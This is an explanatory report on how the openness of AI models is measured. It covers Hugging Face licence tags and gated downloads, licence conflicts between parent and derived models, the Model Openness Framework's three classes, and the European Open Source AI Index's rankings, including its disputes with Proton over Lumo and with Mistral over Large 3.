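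On March 25, 2025, eight days after the AI Index team took its copy of Epoch's data, DeepSeek (2025) released DeepSeek-V3-0324, an update to DeepSeek-V3, under the MIT licence. The update belongs in the unrestricted weights category, but the original version's label still depends on the older licence. If Epoch treated the two versions as one model and applied the new terms, the strictest count for 2024 would rise from seven models to eight.

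## Hugging Face licence tags and gated downloads

On Hugging Face, the people who upload models label them, whereas Epoch's staff label the models in Epoch's database. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the site on February 28, 2026, about 700 times the number of models Epoch records. The site, known as the Hub, hosts files, but researchers also use it as a registry because each model's page can show a licence, a base model and a list of datasets.

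### What the uploader fills in

On the Hub, a model card is a text file named README.md, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. Metadata at the top of the file supplies the labels people use to filter models on the Hub. In an example from Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, the metadata for camembert-base, a French language model, lists the language as French, the licence as MIT and the dataset as "oscar", a collection of web text.

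A short value such as "Oscar" doesn't show which version or part of the dataset the developer used. The licence tag is usually a standard name. If no standard name fits, the uploader enters "other" and adds a name and a link, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines*, a third-party summary. A search for "other" can therefore return both a nearly unrestricted model and a research-only one, and the user has to open each link to tell them apart.

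The base model field names the model the uploader started from. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also recommends using it to link a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, to the original. These links let people trace a model's ancestry, much as the arrows in Ecosystem Graphs do. But the *Annotated Model Card Template* marks the field as optional. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 29.6% of the 1,922,385 models on the Hub in August 2025 had a declared base model. Some of the others had none to declare because their developers trained them from scratch.

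### Gated downloads

By default, anyone can download a public model, but a developer can gate it by turning on access requests. Users must then agree to share their username and email address with the developer before they can get the files. The developer can also ask for more information, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. *HuggingfaceClient.Hub.GatedRepos*, part of the documentation for the huggingface_client programming library, shows that the developer can also accept or reject individual requests, or cancel access later.

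A gate can be a form that everyone passes, in which case the weights are still open in the ordinary sense. It can also be an application that the developer may reject, which is closer to the access Meta gave researchers to the largest version of OPT.

Even a gate that is easy to pass causes some inconvenience, because Hugging Face grants access to individuals rather than organisations, so every member of a research group has to apply. Cancelling someone's access stops further downloads but can't remove the copies that person already has.

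*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that gated models, which include Meta's Llama models, accounted for 3.6% of 2025 downloads in its sample. The gate doesn't carry over to modified versions, because every new repository starts out ungated. If someone fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result, people may be able to download it without seeing Meta's terms.

### A looser tag on a stricter model

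A developer might fine-tune Gemma 2 9B and upload the result with the tag "apache-2.0". The fine-tuned weights are a modified version of weights that Google released under its own terms, though the tag may look reasonable because it matches the licence on Gemma's code.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes the relevant conditions from Google's Gemma agreement. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative must give the recipient a copy of the agreement, which also forbids some uses, including sexually explicit chat. Apache 2.0 has no such restriction, so if a Gemma derivative is tagged Apache 2.0, a company planning an adult chatbot would not learn from the tag that Google's terms prohibit the product.

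The company should assume that Google's terms apply, because the developer can't grant rights that Google withheld. The Apache licence can cover only what the developer added. *The Truth Was Never Gone* takes the same view of models derived from Gemma and Llama. The developer should have tagged the model with the Gemma licence and included the agreement in the repository.

The company never agreed to Google's terms and may not have seen them. If copyright covers the weights, this doesn't help the company, because only Google's agreement gives it permission to copy them. If copyright doesn't cover weights, as Chae and colleagues suspect, Google would have to rely mainly on contract law, and it is less clear that a contract binds someone who got the model from a third party. Following the base model's terms is safer in both cases.

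### How often licences change from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a model and its parent, and found that the two had different licences in 15% of cases. Gemma's licence changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, as in the example above.

To find the general direction of change, Laufer and colleagues counted how often models moved from each of the 20 most common licences to each of the others, then searched for the ordering that best fitted these moves. This ordering starts with the Gemma and Llama 3.1 licences and ends mostly with open-source and Creative Commons licences, and 84% of the changes follow it. They suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

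However, the ordering does not run consistently from strict to loose, since MIT comes before one of the non-commercial licences. Also, not every change is a breach, because a developer may put stricter terms on a model derived from an MIT-licensed one, and a company can relicense its own work.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* examines whether the licences in a chain of models are compatible. More than half of the licence fields were empty in its sample of 317,133 language models. The chains the researchers could trace contained 250 distinct sequences of licences, of which they judged 34.8% incompatible. The most common problem was a move from a non-commercial licence to one that allows commercial use. Predicting the missing licences from each model's configuration file and tags raised the number of sequences to 419 and the incompatible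 share to 36.8%.

These percentages equal 87 out of 250 and 154 out of 419, so each sequence seems to count once, however many models share it. The figures therefore don't give the chance that a particular model has a licence conflict.

The still larger study *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected metadata for 1,627,519 models and checked for licence conflicts in 362,424 links between models and the GitHub applications that use them. It found conflicts in 35.5% of the links. In 85% of those conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one.

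The result depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Many AI licences require applications to include the original terms, so the researchers' rules treat a permissive licence on the application as a violation. The rate fell to 3.2% when they instead used the European Union's compatibility rules, which don't treat AI licences this way. That figure probably misses real breaches. But some of the applications counted under the researchers' own rules probably did nothing wrong, because a developer can release code under MIT that downloads Llama when it runs, without redistributing or relicensing Llama.

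The same study found conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links between datasets and models. These are harder to interpret because it is unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

### Tags without the licence text

*Permissive-Washing* (Jewitt et al.) checked whether models tagged MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause came with the licence text and copyright notice that those licences require. It covered 4,077 models with traceable links to datasets and GitHub applications. Only 171 models (4.2%) included the full licence text, and 132 (3.2%) included both the text and a copyright notice. Of the GitHub applications, 74.2% included both.

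Large organisations did no better. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on the Hub, seven had both the licence text and the notice. Hugging Face's policy calls for a licence file, but Jewitt and colleagues found that the company does not enforce it.

They argue that a permissive tag without the licence text leaves users in legal doubt, though they note that they are not lawyers. The omission is a problem for someone who redistributes a model and has no notice to pass on. It seems less serious for someone who only runs the model, since a company that tagged its own work Apache 2.0 would struggle to argue that it had not given permission. The mislabelled Gemma model carries more risk, because Google never agreed to the tag.

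### How much the cards contain

According to Hugging Face's course, uploaders can publish a model without a model card. About a third of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no card, but nearly all of the popular models that Chae and colleagues studied had one. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Cards for derived models were on average about half as long as those of their parent models. Roughly 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

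More popular models tend to have longer model cards, though a long card can still omit a description of the training data. Wu and colleagues found a median length of 451 words for the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 models and 234 words for the bottom 80%.

Uploaders may neglect model cards even when they consider the information important. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on the Hub and 95 who use them in software. Of the publishers who answered the question, 48.8% rated the licence as critical when choosing a model, and the same share rated the base model as critical. The researchers attribute incomplete documentation partly to time pressure and technical complexity. Only about 7% of the publishers invited took part, and they may care more about documentation than most publishers do.

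### Which models have public training data

Jewitt and colleagues found that 136,890 models, or 7.1% of those on the Hub in August 2025, had a training dataset listed in their metadata. Longpre and colleagues measured disclosure differently and got a much higher figure. They used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. They then took the 200 most-downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, which accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Trained annotators read the model cards and, where necessary, papers and code repositories to find out what the developers had disclosed.

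| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data named and public | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| No information on training data | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| No documented licence | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

The remaining downloads in the first two rows were of models whose developers either described the data only in general terms or named datasets that were not public. The 39.8% figure is so much higher than the 7.1% figure because it gives popular models more weight and because annotators accepted information from outside the metadata.

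The trend is harder to interpret because annotators of derived models were instructed to consider only the data used to make the derivative, not the data used to train its base model. A version of Llama fine-tuned on a public dataset would count as having public training data, even though Meta has not released Llama's training data. The 39.8% therefore doesn't measure the share of downloads whose models an outsider could reproduce.

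The rule can also understate disclosure. Under the instructions, a derivative of BERT, an older Google model with public training data, counts as undisclosed if its card mentions no additional data, but a quantised copy may have none to mention. Quantised models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, so the rule may explain part of that year's fall in disclosure. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because many popular quantised models are copies of Llama and Qwen, whose original training data is not public.

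### Wide coverage, unchecked claims

Curated registries leave out most small models and modified copies. The Hub includes any that someone has uploaded, which makes it the best of these sources for studying how people adapt models. It can't show much about models that developers offer only through an API.

The Hub's breadth also makes simple percentages misleading. After Wu and colleagues removed recent uploads and repositories under 300 mebibytes, 967,002 models remained, and only 66,909 of those had at least two likes. A percentage of all models on the Hub therefore mostly describes models that few people have shown interest in. Weighting by downloads better reflects what people use, although automated software accounts for some downloads.

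Hugging Face licence tags do not go through the kind of check used in Ecosystem Graphs, where a maintainer must approve each entry against a public source. Users can question a tag on the model's discussion page, but only if they notice a problem. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gathered 255 licence discussions from model and dataset pages.

A user who needs to rely on a licence can follow the base model links back to the original model and read its terms. If the uploader left the base model field empty, the configuration file may help identify the parent. For example, the file for rockchatbot, a small chatbot on the Hub, contains the name "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", so its parent is probably that Microsoft model.

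## The Model Openness Framework and its three classes

A model's page on Hugging Face normally shows one licence tag, even if the developer released the code and the weights under different terms. Under the Model Openness Framework (MOF), an assessor lists the components the developer released, checks the licence terms of each one, and places the whole release in one of three classes or in none.

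The framework comes from the Generative AI Commons, a community project within LF AI & Data. LF AI & Data is the AI branch of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the framework, and LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) turns it into formal requirements.

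### Completeness and openness

White and colleagues object that people use "open" to describe whether a developer has released something, how thorough the release is, and what its licence allows. They use "completeness" for the availability of components and "openness" only for the licence. A component is open if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and share it for any purpose. Le Hors (2026), in the conference presentation *MOT*, calls openness a "binary property", so a component is either open or not.

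*Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) describes completeness as comprehensive, well-documented information about every item, but the specification does little to enforce this. A data card, which is a document describing a dataset, "must" have an open licence but "should" cover how the developer collected the data, and "should" marks a recommendation. A card with very little detail could therefore pass.

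### The 17 components

The classes are cumulative, and Class I is the highest. Class III (Open Model) is meant to let people use, fine-tune and build products on a model. Class II (Open Tooling) adds what they need to understand the training process and check the developer's benchmark scores. Class I (Open Science) adds what they need to audit the whole process and build a similar model.

| Component | Class | Accepted licence |
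| --- | --- | --- |
| Model architecture, as code | III | OSI-approved |
| Final weights | III | Open data licence preferred; OSI-approved accepted |
| Technical report, or a research paper | III | Open content licence |
| Evaluation results | III | Open content licence |
| Model card | III | Open content licence |
| Data card | III | Open content licence |
| Sample outputs | III, optional | None needed |
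| Training, validation and testing code | II | OSI-approved |
| Inference code, which runs the model | II | OSI-approved |
| Evaluation code | II | OSI-approved |
| Evaluation data | II | Open data or content licence |
| Supporting libraries and tools | II, optional in some versions | OSI-approved |
| Research paper, or a detailed technical report | I | Open content licence |
| Datasets | I | Any licence, or none |
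| Data-preprocessing code | I | OSI-approved |
| Intermediate checkpoints and training logs | I | Open data licence preferred for checkpoints |
| Model metadata | I, optional | Open data licence |

The specification's preferred licence for documentation is CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with attribution. For data, the preferred licence is generally CDLA-Permissive-2.0, from the Linux Foundation.

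One document can count as several components. Evaluation results can appear in the technical report, for example, and the data card can be part of the model card. Developers don't have to redistribute a widely available benchmark if they name the version they used.

The versions differ on supporting libraries and tools. The specification requires developers to release any they wrote themselves, while Osborne and Le Hors mark the whole item as optional. The Open Source Initiative based a checklist for its own definition of open-source AI on the Model Openness Framework.

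### Which licences count for weights

White and colleagues regard weights as data and think software licences suit them poorly. Most permissive software licences don't mention data, so they think a developer might try to charge royalties after a model had become popular. They call this an untested grey area. The framework still accepts Apache 2.0 and MIT for weights, which is practical because so many developers already use those licences.

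Licences that restrict use do not meet the Model Openness Framework's requirements. White and colleagues call BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, "source-available" rather than open because it has a RAIL licence. They count EleutherAI's GPT-J as open because its licence is Apache 2.0. Osborne lists Gemma's weights under restrictive terms too, so Gemma cannot enter any class, whatever the licence on its code.

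Giving each component a suitable licence proved awkward. Osborne acknowledged that the system was complicated for developers, that most users do not understand what the licences imply, and that users might not notice if one component's terms changed. He now recommends OpenMDW for weights. This permissive licence can cover a model's weights, code, data and documentation together, and it places no conditions on the model's outputs. According to the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, OpenMDW grew out of the effort to put the framework into practice.

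### Training data the developer cannot license

Developers often train on web text that they do not own and have no right to release under an open licence. The specification therefore makes an exception for datasets. To reach Class I, a developer must provide the training data, but may do so under any licence or none. Links to curated datasets hosted elsewhere are enough if the developer also publishes the preprocessing code.

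Other accounts of the framework contradict this exception. White and colleagues accept unlicensed datasets in their table of licences, but say in their list of limitations that data must have an open licence. Le Hors's slides require an open licence for every component. The documentation for the framework's web tool, LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool*, states as a general rule that a component with no licence is not open. The examples below follow the specification because it is the formal text, but the tool might treat unlicensed data differently.

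The exception helps developers who can share data but cannot license it, though not those who cannot lawfully share the data at all, such as a company that trained on private medical records. The specification recommends documenting any privacy limits on sharing but does not say that a model with withheld data can still be in Class I.

Unlicensed data also gives users fewer rights than the name "Open Science" suggests. They can search the data for test questions or private information, but they may need the owners' permission or a copyright exception to copy it and train another model.

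### Classifying two models

White and colleagues describe a seven-step process, which ends with the developer declaring a class and displaying a badge. The steps that determine the class amount to this:

1. List everything the developer released, with its location and licence.
2. Match each item to the framework's components.
3. Cross out every component without an open licence, except the training datasets.
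4. If any required Class III component is now missing, the release has no class.
5. Otherwise, assign the highest class whose required components all remain, including those of the classes below it.

The third step involves some interpretation. White and colleagues say that a model with unsuitable licences cannot be classified, but they also say to choose the highest class in which every required component has an open licence. The second instruction is more sensible. Under the first, a model could lose its class because its developer published training code under a non-commercial licence, and regain it if the developer withdrew the code.

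Ai2's Olmo 3 is a good test of the upper classes. The European Open Source AI Index, a separate tracker, lists the Olmo 3.1 update under Apache 2.0 on its *OLMo* page. The technical report describes the model and its evaluation results, and the architecture is available as code. Along with a model card and a description of the data, these meet the requirements for Class III. The training and evaluation code and public software for running the model bring the release to Class II. Ai2 also published the training data, preprocessing code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, so Olmo 3 belongs in Class I if its documents have open licences too.

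A careful developer could still fail that last condition. Researchers often post papers under terms that let a preprint server distribute them but do not let readers modify or republish them. The specification requires an open licence for the technical report, so if it is read literally, an otherwise complete model whose only report had those terms would not qualify for any class.

The French company Mistral released the language model Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 with permissively licensed weights. Osborne lists the Mixtral models under Apache 2.0. The architecture code is public, and a paper reports benchmark results. Mistral did not release the training data or the full training code, which rules out Classes I and II.

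Whether Mixtral reaches Class III depends on the data card. White and colleagues cite the Mixtral paper as an example of limited information about training data. An assessor who accepted a brief mention of the data as a data card would put Mixtral in Class III. But the specification describes a data card as providing summary statistics and other details, so Mixtral seems not to qualify for any class.

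Other researchers' classifications also look generous. *MultiFinBen* (2025), which tests language models on financial tasks, says few models advertised as open meet even the Class III criteria, yet it puts most of the models it tests in that class. It places one, llava-v1.6-vicuna-13b, in Class II. That model should probably have no class, because it is built on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, and White and colleagues name the Llama 2 licence as one that isn't open.

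A single change can move a model by one class or remove it from the framework. The table starts with Olmo 3 in Class I and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the release | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Training data has no licence | Class I |
| Developer withholds the training data | Class II |
| Developer withholds the intermediate checkpoints | Class II |
| Training code has a non-commercial licence | Class III |
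| Developer withholds the evaluation code | Class III |
| Weights have Llama 4's licence | No class |
| No document describes the training data | No class |

A model can still qualify for two of the framework's three classes if its developer withholds trillions of tokens of training data, but it qualifies for none if the developer leaves out a short description of that data. This is odd, because anyone with the full dataset could write the description.

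### The Model Openness Tool

LF AI & Data released a beta version of the Model Openness Tool at a conference in Paris in 2024. The tool's website has a catalogue of models and a form for assessing new ones. A user selects the licence for each component, and the tool works out the class. LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Framework (MOF)*, the tool's introductory page, mentions 16 questions rather than 17, probably because the form treats final weights and intermediate checkpoints as one component.

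If a component has no licence of its own, the tool applies the licence for that type of material (documents, for example) or, if there is none, the licence for the whole release. An open licence of the wrong type produces a warning but still passes. One Apache 2.0 licence can therefore cover the weights, code and documentation.

The specification also requires every release to include a licence file. Jewitt and colleagues found that few of the permissively tagged Hugging Face models they checked included the licence text, so a strict assessor might reject many releases that pass on the web form.

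White and colleagues expected developers to classify their own models, without a central authority. A good reason to involve developers is that outsiders have a hard time finding the required components, as a participant noted in *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum.

Anyone can also propose a new model or a correction through the project's GitHub repository. Amber, a language model from the LLM360 project, got its badge in a similar way. The user lehors, who appears to be Le Hors, the specification's editor, proposed the badge in *Add MOT badge to README.md file*. The proposal stated that Amber qualified for Class I, and the model's maintainers accepted the change. The European Open Source AI Index's *Amber* supports part of that classification, since it records public pre-training and fine-tuning data.

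The tool was still active in May 2026, when Le Hors demonstrated it at a conference. Neither his slides nor the tool's documentation gives the number of models in the catalogue. The catalogue can include only a small share of public models, since people submit entries individually and Osborne estimated that users upload about 5,000 models to Hugging Face every day. Readers therefore cannot judge how open a model is from its absence from the catalogue.

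### One order for very different releases

The framework makes a separate yes-or-no judgement about each component of a model, instead of a single one about the whole model. A licence that bans a few harmful uses fails as completely as one that bans all commercial use. White and colleagues intend this strictness, following the open-source rule that a program either qualifies or does not. One advantage is that a developer can't make up for restrictive weights by publishing more documentation, as might happen with an averaged score.

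The rule suits a company that wants no restrictions on use, but it can mislead a researcher. BLOOM has no class because of its licence, yet in August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index listed BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, near the top, just above Olmo 3. A researcher who filtered models by MOF class would miss a release that may have much of the material they need.

A model in a lower class can also be more useful for some research than one in a higher class. Suppose one developer publishes a model's training data, preprocessing code and checkpoints but not its evaluation code. Another publishes all the code but keeps the training data secret. If both meet the other requirements, the first model is in Class III and the second is in the higher Class II, but someone looking for benchmark questions in the training data can use only the first. A project that publishes full recipes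 without weights, as *Physics of Language Models* did for one type of model, has no class.

White and colleagues prefer classes to a calculated index because classes show developers which components to release next. They also warn readers not to treat the classes as degrees of openness, since the classes measure how complete a release is once its components are open. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the classes as "increasing degrees of openness", and the tool's introductory page refers to a scale of openness from 1 to 3, so it is understandable if users read the classes as a ranking. The tool's page for each model is more useful, because it shows which components have valid licences, which have invalid ones, and which the developer hasn't released.

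Class III may also be too low a threshold. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum, in *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, called a Class III release "barely useful for inference" because it need not include the code for running the model. That seems too harsh for models with common architectures, which standard software can usually run. The objection is stronger for a new architecture, since users might have to write the missing code themselves.

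### The authors' limitations and replies

White and colleagues acknowledge that the framework depends on developers being honest about what they release. They respond that false claims would harm a developer's reputation and that users can dispute them. These safeguards should work better for well-known models than for obscure ones, whose entries few people are likely to check.

The Model Openness Framework accepts that a class does not measure a model's quality, bias or safety, but argues that open models and data make outside audits possible. This is a good answer for Class I, but less so for Class III, where auditors can test a model's behaviour and study its weights but may have neither the training data nor the developer's evaluation code.

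The Model Openness Framework paper encourages developers to use authorised data and leaves the legal questions about copyright to courts and legislators. It concedes that a simple classification may miss some nuances and says later versions could address them. On developers who don't want to release their work without restrictions, it says little more than that the framework must persuade them and that openness has to be balanced against privacy, intellectual property and commercial pressures.

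White and colleagues also say that the framework does not fully suit reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use in post-training. The specification requires the reinforcement learning code for Class II, but it lists simulation environments, in which a model can practise tasks, among the supporting libraries and tools. Some versions make these libraries and tools optional. Under those versions, a developer could withhold the environments and still reach Class I, even though others could not then repeat that part of the training.

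## The European Open Source AI Index

The European Open Source AI Index grades each part of a release as open, partial or closed and ranks models on the combined result. A model with restrictively licensed weights can still place well if its developer disclosed nearly everything else, whereas under the Model Openness Framework that licence would leave the whole release without a class. The index covers only models whose developers call them open, because its purpose is to check those claims, so its results don't measure how open AI models are in general.

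### From Opening Up ChatGPT to a European database

The index began in July 2023 as Opening Up ChatGPT, a public table that compared supposedly open chat models with OpenAI's closed one. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse ran the project from Radboud University in the Netherlands and described it in *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023). AIhub's *Open alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise* (2023) reported an early finding that the makers of Falcon 40B-instruct encouraged commercial use even though they had built the model partly on Baize, a dataset meant strictly for research.

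The table grew to more than 50 models from over 25 developers. In February 2025, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse launched the European Open Source AI Index as its successor. It has filters, guides and side-by-side comparisons because, they explained, not everyone likes looking at enormous tables (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025). Radboud University hosts the index as a nonprofit resource, and a small team of academics and volunteers maintains it.

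### Dimensions, grades and scores

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, defined 14 dimensions of openness in three groups:

- Availability: the base model's training data, the final model's training data, the base model's weights, the final model's weights, and the training code.
- Documentation: documentation of the code, documentation of the architecture and hardware, a preprint (a paper posted in a public archive without peer review), a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, and a datasheet (a standard description of how the developer collected and prepared the data).
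- Access: a packaged software release, an API, and the licence.

The final model is the one people use, normally after post-training. A dimension is open if the developer has released or documented all of the relevant material, partial if only some of it, and closed if none. For training code, an open grade requires the code for processing the data as well as for training and tuning the model.

The 2024 scoring system gives 1 point for an open grade, 0.5 for a partial grade and 0 for a closed grade, and it weights every dimension equally. A developer that released only the base and final weights, under an open licence, would score at most 3 points out of 14.

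By April 2026 the website had dropped the package and API dimensions, leaving 12. The change was reasonable because a company can sell API access to a model while keeping everything else about it secret. Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, a copy of the index's contributor guidelines from about August 2025, has the same three grades but no scoring formula, so it is unclear whether the website still weights the dimensions equally. If it does, the highest possible score is now 12.

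Two definitions also changed between the 2024 paper and these guidelines. In 2024, a RAIL licence counted as open because Liesenfeld and Dingemanse considered limits on harmful use desirable. The guidelines accept only OSI-approved licences, which must cover the data and training code as well as the weights. For base weights, an open grade required both shared weights and an open training procedure in 2024, but the guidelines require only shared weights. BloomZ's licence grade should therefore have fallen and the grade for Mistral's base weights should have risen, without any change to what either developer released.

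### BloomZ and Llama 2

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrated the method on two models with the same "open source" label: BigScience's BloomZ and Meta's Llama 2.

| Dimension | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training code | Code for training, fine-tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running the model |
| Base model data | Described in great detail | Unnamed public sources, with no data from Meta's products |
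| Base model weights | Public | Available after a consent form |
| Final model data | xP3, a public collection of prompts | Over 1 million human comparisons, which Meta withheld |
| Final model weights | Public | Available on request |
| Code documentation | Good, and actively maintained | None |
| Architecture | Several papers, a code repository and recipes | Less detail, scattered across websites and a preprint |
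| Preprint | Several, with detail on data and fine-tuning | One, vague on both |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Several, including one on the carbon footprint | None known |
| Model card | Architecture, evaluation and links to other documents | Minimal, with nothing on training data |
| Datasheet | Yes | None |
| Package | None | None |
| API | Available through Petals, a shared hosting network | Available after signing up |
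| Licence | Apache 2.0 for code, RAIL for weights | Meta's own licence |

The two licences also differ on whether users must disclose that a text is machine-generated. BloomZ's requires it, whereas Llama 2's only forbids presenting the text as human work. A Llama 2 user could therefore publish the text without comment and let readers assume that a person wrote it.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that only BloomZ had a substantial claim to being open source and that Llama 2 was "at best" open weights. The comparison is strong evidence against labels based on weights alone, which would put both models in the same category. It is less useful as a test of the grading, because the two releases differ so much in openness that almost any assessor would put BloomZ first.

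### The 2024 survey

The same paper covered 40 text generators and six image generators, with OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed reference points. Ai2's OLMo Instruct, BloomZ and LLM360's AmberChat ranked as the most open text models. Roughly the bottom third offered their weights and little or nothing else, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral ranked low, as did many models that smaller developers had built on them.

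Training data was the weakest area. Most models in the lower half of the table came with only generic descriptions of their data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse believed the developers had worded these descriptions to avoid legal scrutiny. Peer-reviewed papers had become rare, and many companies announced their models in blog posts with benchmark tables but little technical detail.

For image generators, the researchers replaced the two dimensions on instruction tuning with watermarking and prompt moderation (filtering what users may ask for). They graded whether the developer documented these features, so a model without a watermark could get full marks for watermarking if its developer said it had none. Stable Diffusion was by far the most open of the six. Researchers were able to audit the datasets behind it and found illegal and harmful content, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could audit the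 datasets behind DALL-E.

Because the survey covered only models advertised as open, a company could avoid a poor grade by making no such claim.

### The ranking of August 2026

The European Open Source AI Index updated its list on August 27, 2026. It had 123 entries, including these:

| Position | Model | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | YuLan-Mini | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence |
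| 2 | Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative |
| 3 | BLOOMZ | BigScience |
| 4 | OLMo (Olmo 3) | Ai2 |
| 61 | GPT OSS | OpenAI |
| 74 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek |
| 86 | Llama 4 | Meta |
| 96 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral |
| 118 | Qwen | Alibaba |
| 122 | Grok 2 | xAI |
| 123 | Lumo | Proton |

The European Open Source AI Index lists models from most to least open. It described the models in its July 2025 list as "ranked by openness", and Dingemanse has called Lumo, now in last place, the least open assistant the team had ever added.

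Small differences in position may mean nothing. The 12 models in positions 90 to 101, including Mistral Large 3, are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests they have the same score. Positions can also change a great deal when the team revises a few grades. Fietje, a Dutch model based on Microsoft's Phi-2, rose from 41st in April 2026 to 18th in August, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 53rd to 74th. The index listed the same base model for each on both dates.

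A model can rank high in the index even if an outsider could not reproduce it from scratch, because high scores on other dimensions can make up for missing base model data. Skywork-OR1 ranked 15th in August, although its developer started from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, whose original training data is not public.

### The case against a single test

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call openness "composite", because a model has many parts that a developer can release separately, and "gradient", because each part can be more or less open. In their launch post for the index, they compare openness to press freedom, which rankings assess by combining judgements about law, politics and society, rather than to temperature, which is a single quantity.

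Their 2024 paper describes several ways to simplify the grades. An assessor can add them into a score, divide the scores into bands like those on European energy labels, or draw one line between open and closed. Each step discards information. The simplest method is to look at only one dimension, but the answer then depends heavily on which one. Almost half of the text generators in the survey would have seemed open if judged by weights alone, but only a handful if judged by instruction-tuning data.

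The researchers worry most about judging openness by the licence, since a company could put an open-source licence on the weights, disclose nothing about the data, and still get the benefits of being open source. They call this open-washing. The benefits can be legal as well as promotional, because the EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare the situation to fair trade coffee, which began as a grassroots movement and, they say, became a marketing tool after large companies weakened its standards.

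They also argue that open-washing draws funding and attention away from smaller projects that release much more. They support this mainly by analogy and with examples of uncritical press coverage, not with funding data. Open weights have also helped some of those projects. Ai2 built Tülu, which ranked 33rd in the index in August 2026, on Llama 3.1, which ranked 89th.

### Lumo

Proton, a Swiss company known for private email, launched the chat assistant Lumo in July 2025. In marketing written in Lumo's voice, Proton claimed that "my code is fully open source" and that anyone could therefore verify that the assistant was private and secure. Proton also said Lumo was based on open-source language models, but did not name them in its marketing.

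Dingemanse (2025) assessed Lumo in August 2025 and found nothing open about it, although it was claimed to be open. The European Open Source AI Index's *Lumo AI* entry recorded no disclosed weights, training data or training code, no model card and no clear licence. A trace in the web app's code pointed to Mistral 7B, but Proton had not confirmed which models Lumo used.

Proton replied on Bluesky that "Lumo isn't a model; it uses open models", and that they were named in its privacy policy, which listed Nemo, OpenHands 32B, OLMO 2 32B and Mistral Small 3. Dingemanse answered on September 1 that the only public code he could find was for the mobile and web apps. Proton had not released the system prompt or the method for deciding which model handles each question. He compared Proton's claim to Microsoft calling Windows open source because it had published the code for Windows Terminal, one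 of its programs.

Dingemanse was right about the wording, because public app code can't support a claim that anyone can verify the whole assistant. It lets people check what the app sends to Proton, but not what happens on Proton's servers. Lumo's last place in the ranking is harder to interpret, because at least one of the listed models, OLMO 2, was among the most open available, and users can download it from Ai2 to study it.

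Dingemanse also argued that Lumo could be no more open than the least open model it uses. The index does not apply this rule elsewhere. Tülu, for example, ranks far above the Llama model it came from. He acknowledged that Lumo might not be enough of a single system to belong in the index. A year later, the index still listed Lumo, with its base model marked as undisclosed.

### Mistral 3

Mistral released its Mistral 3 family on December 2, 2025, including Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. The weights are under an Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) calls Large 3 one of the best "open weight" models in the world, but also places it among "open-source models" and promises the transparency of open source. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* describes it as "fully open source".

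Liesenfeld responded the same day in a post for the European Open Source AI Index. He accused Mistral of open-washing, saying it treated "open-weight" and "open-source" as the same thing while keeping its training data secret. He found this especially jarring because Mistral had recently signed an Open Source Initiative letter supporting open data. According to Dingemanse, Mistral had earlier switched from "open source" to the more precise "open weights" after pressure from the index's team.

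The two cases differ in how much the companies released. Proton's claim was about an assistant whose essential parts users could not examine. Mistral released the weights it had advertised, under a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves for software, and its announcement used the accurate term alongside the disputed term "open source". Whether "open source" was misleading depends on whether the term requires training data, which is disputed. Mistral's promise of transparency is harder to defend because the company disclosed nothing about the data.

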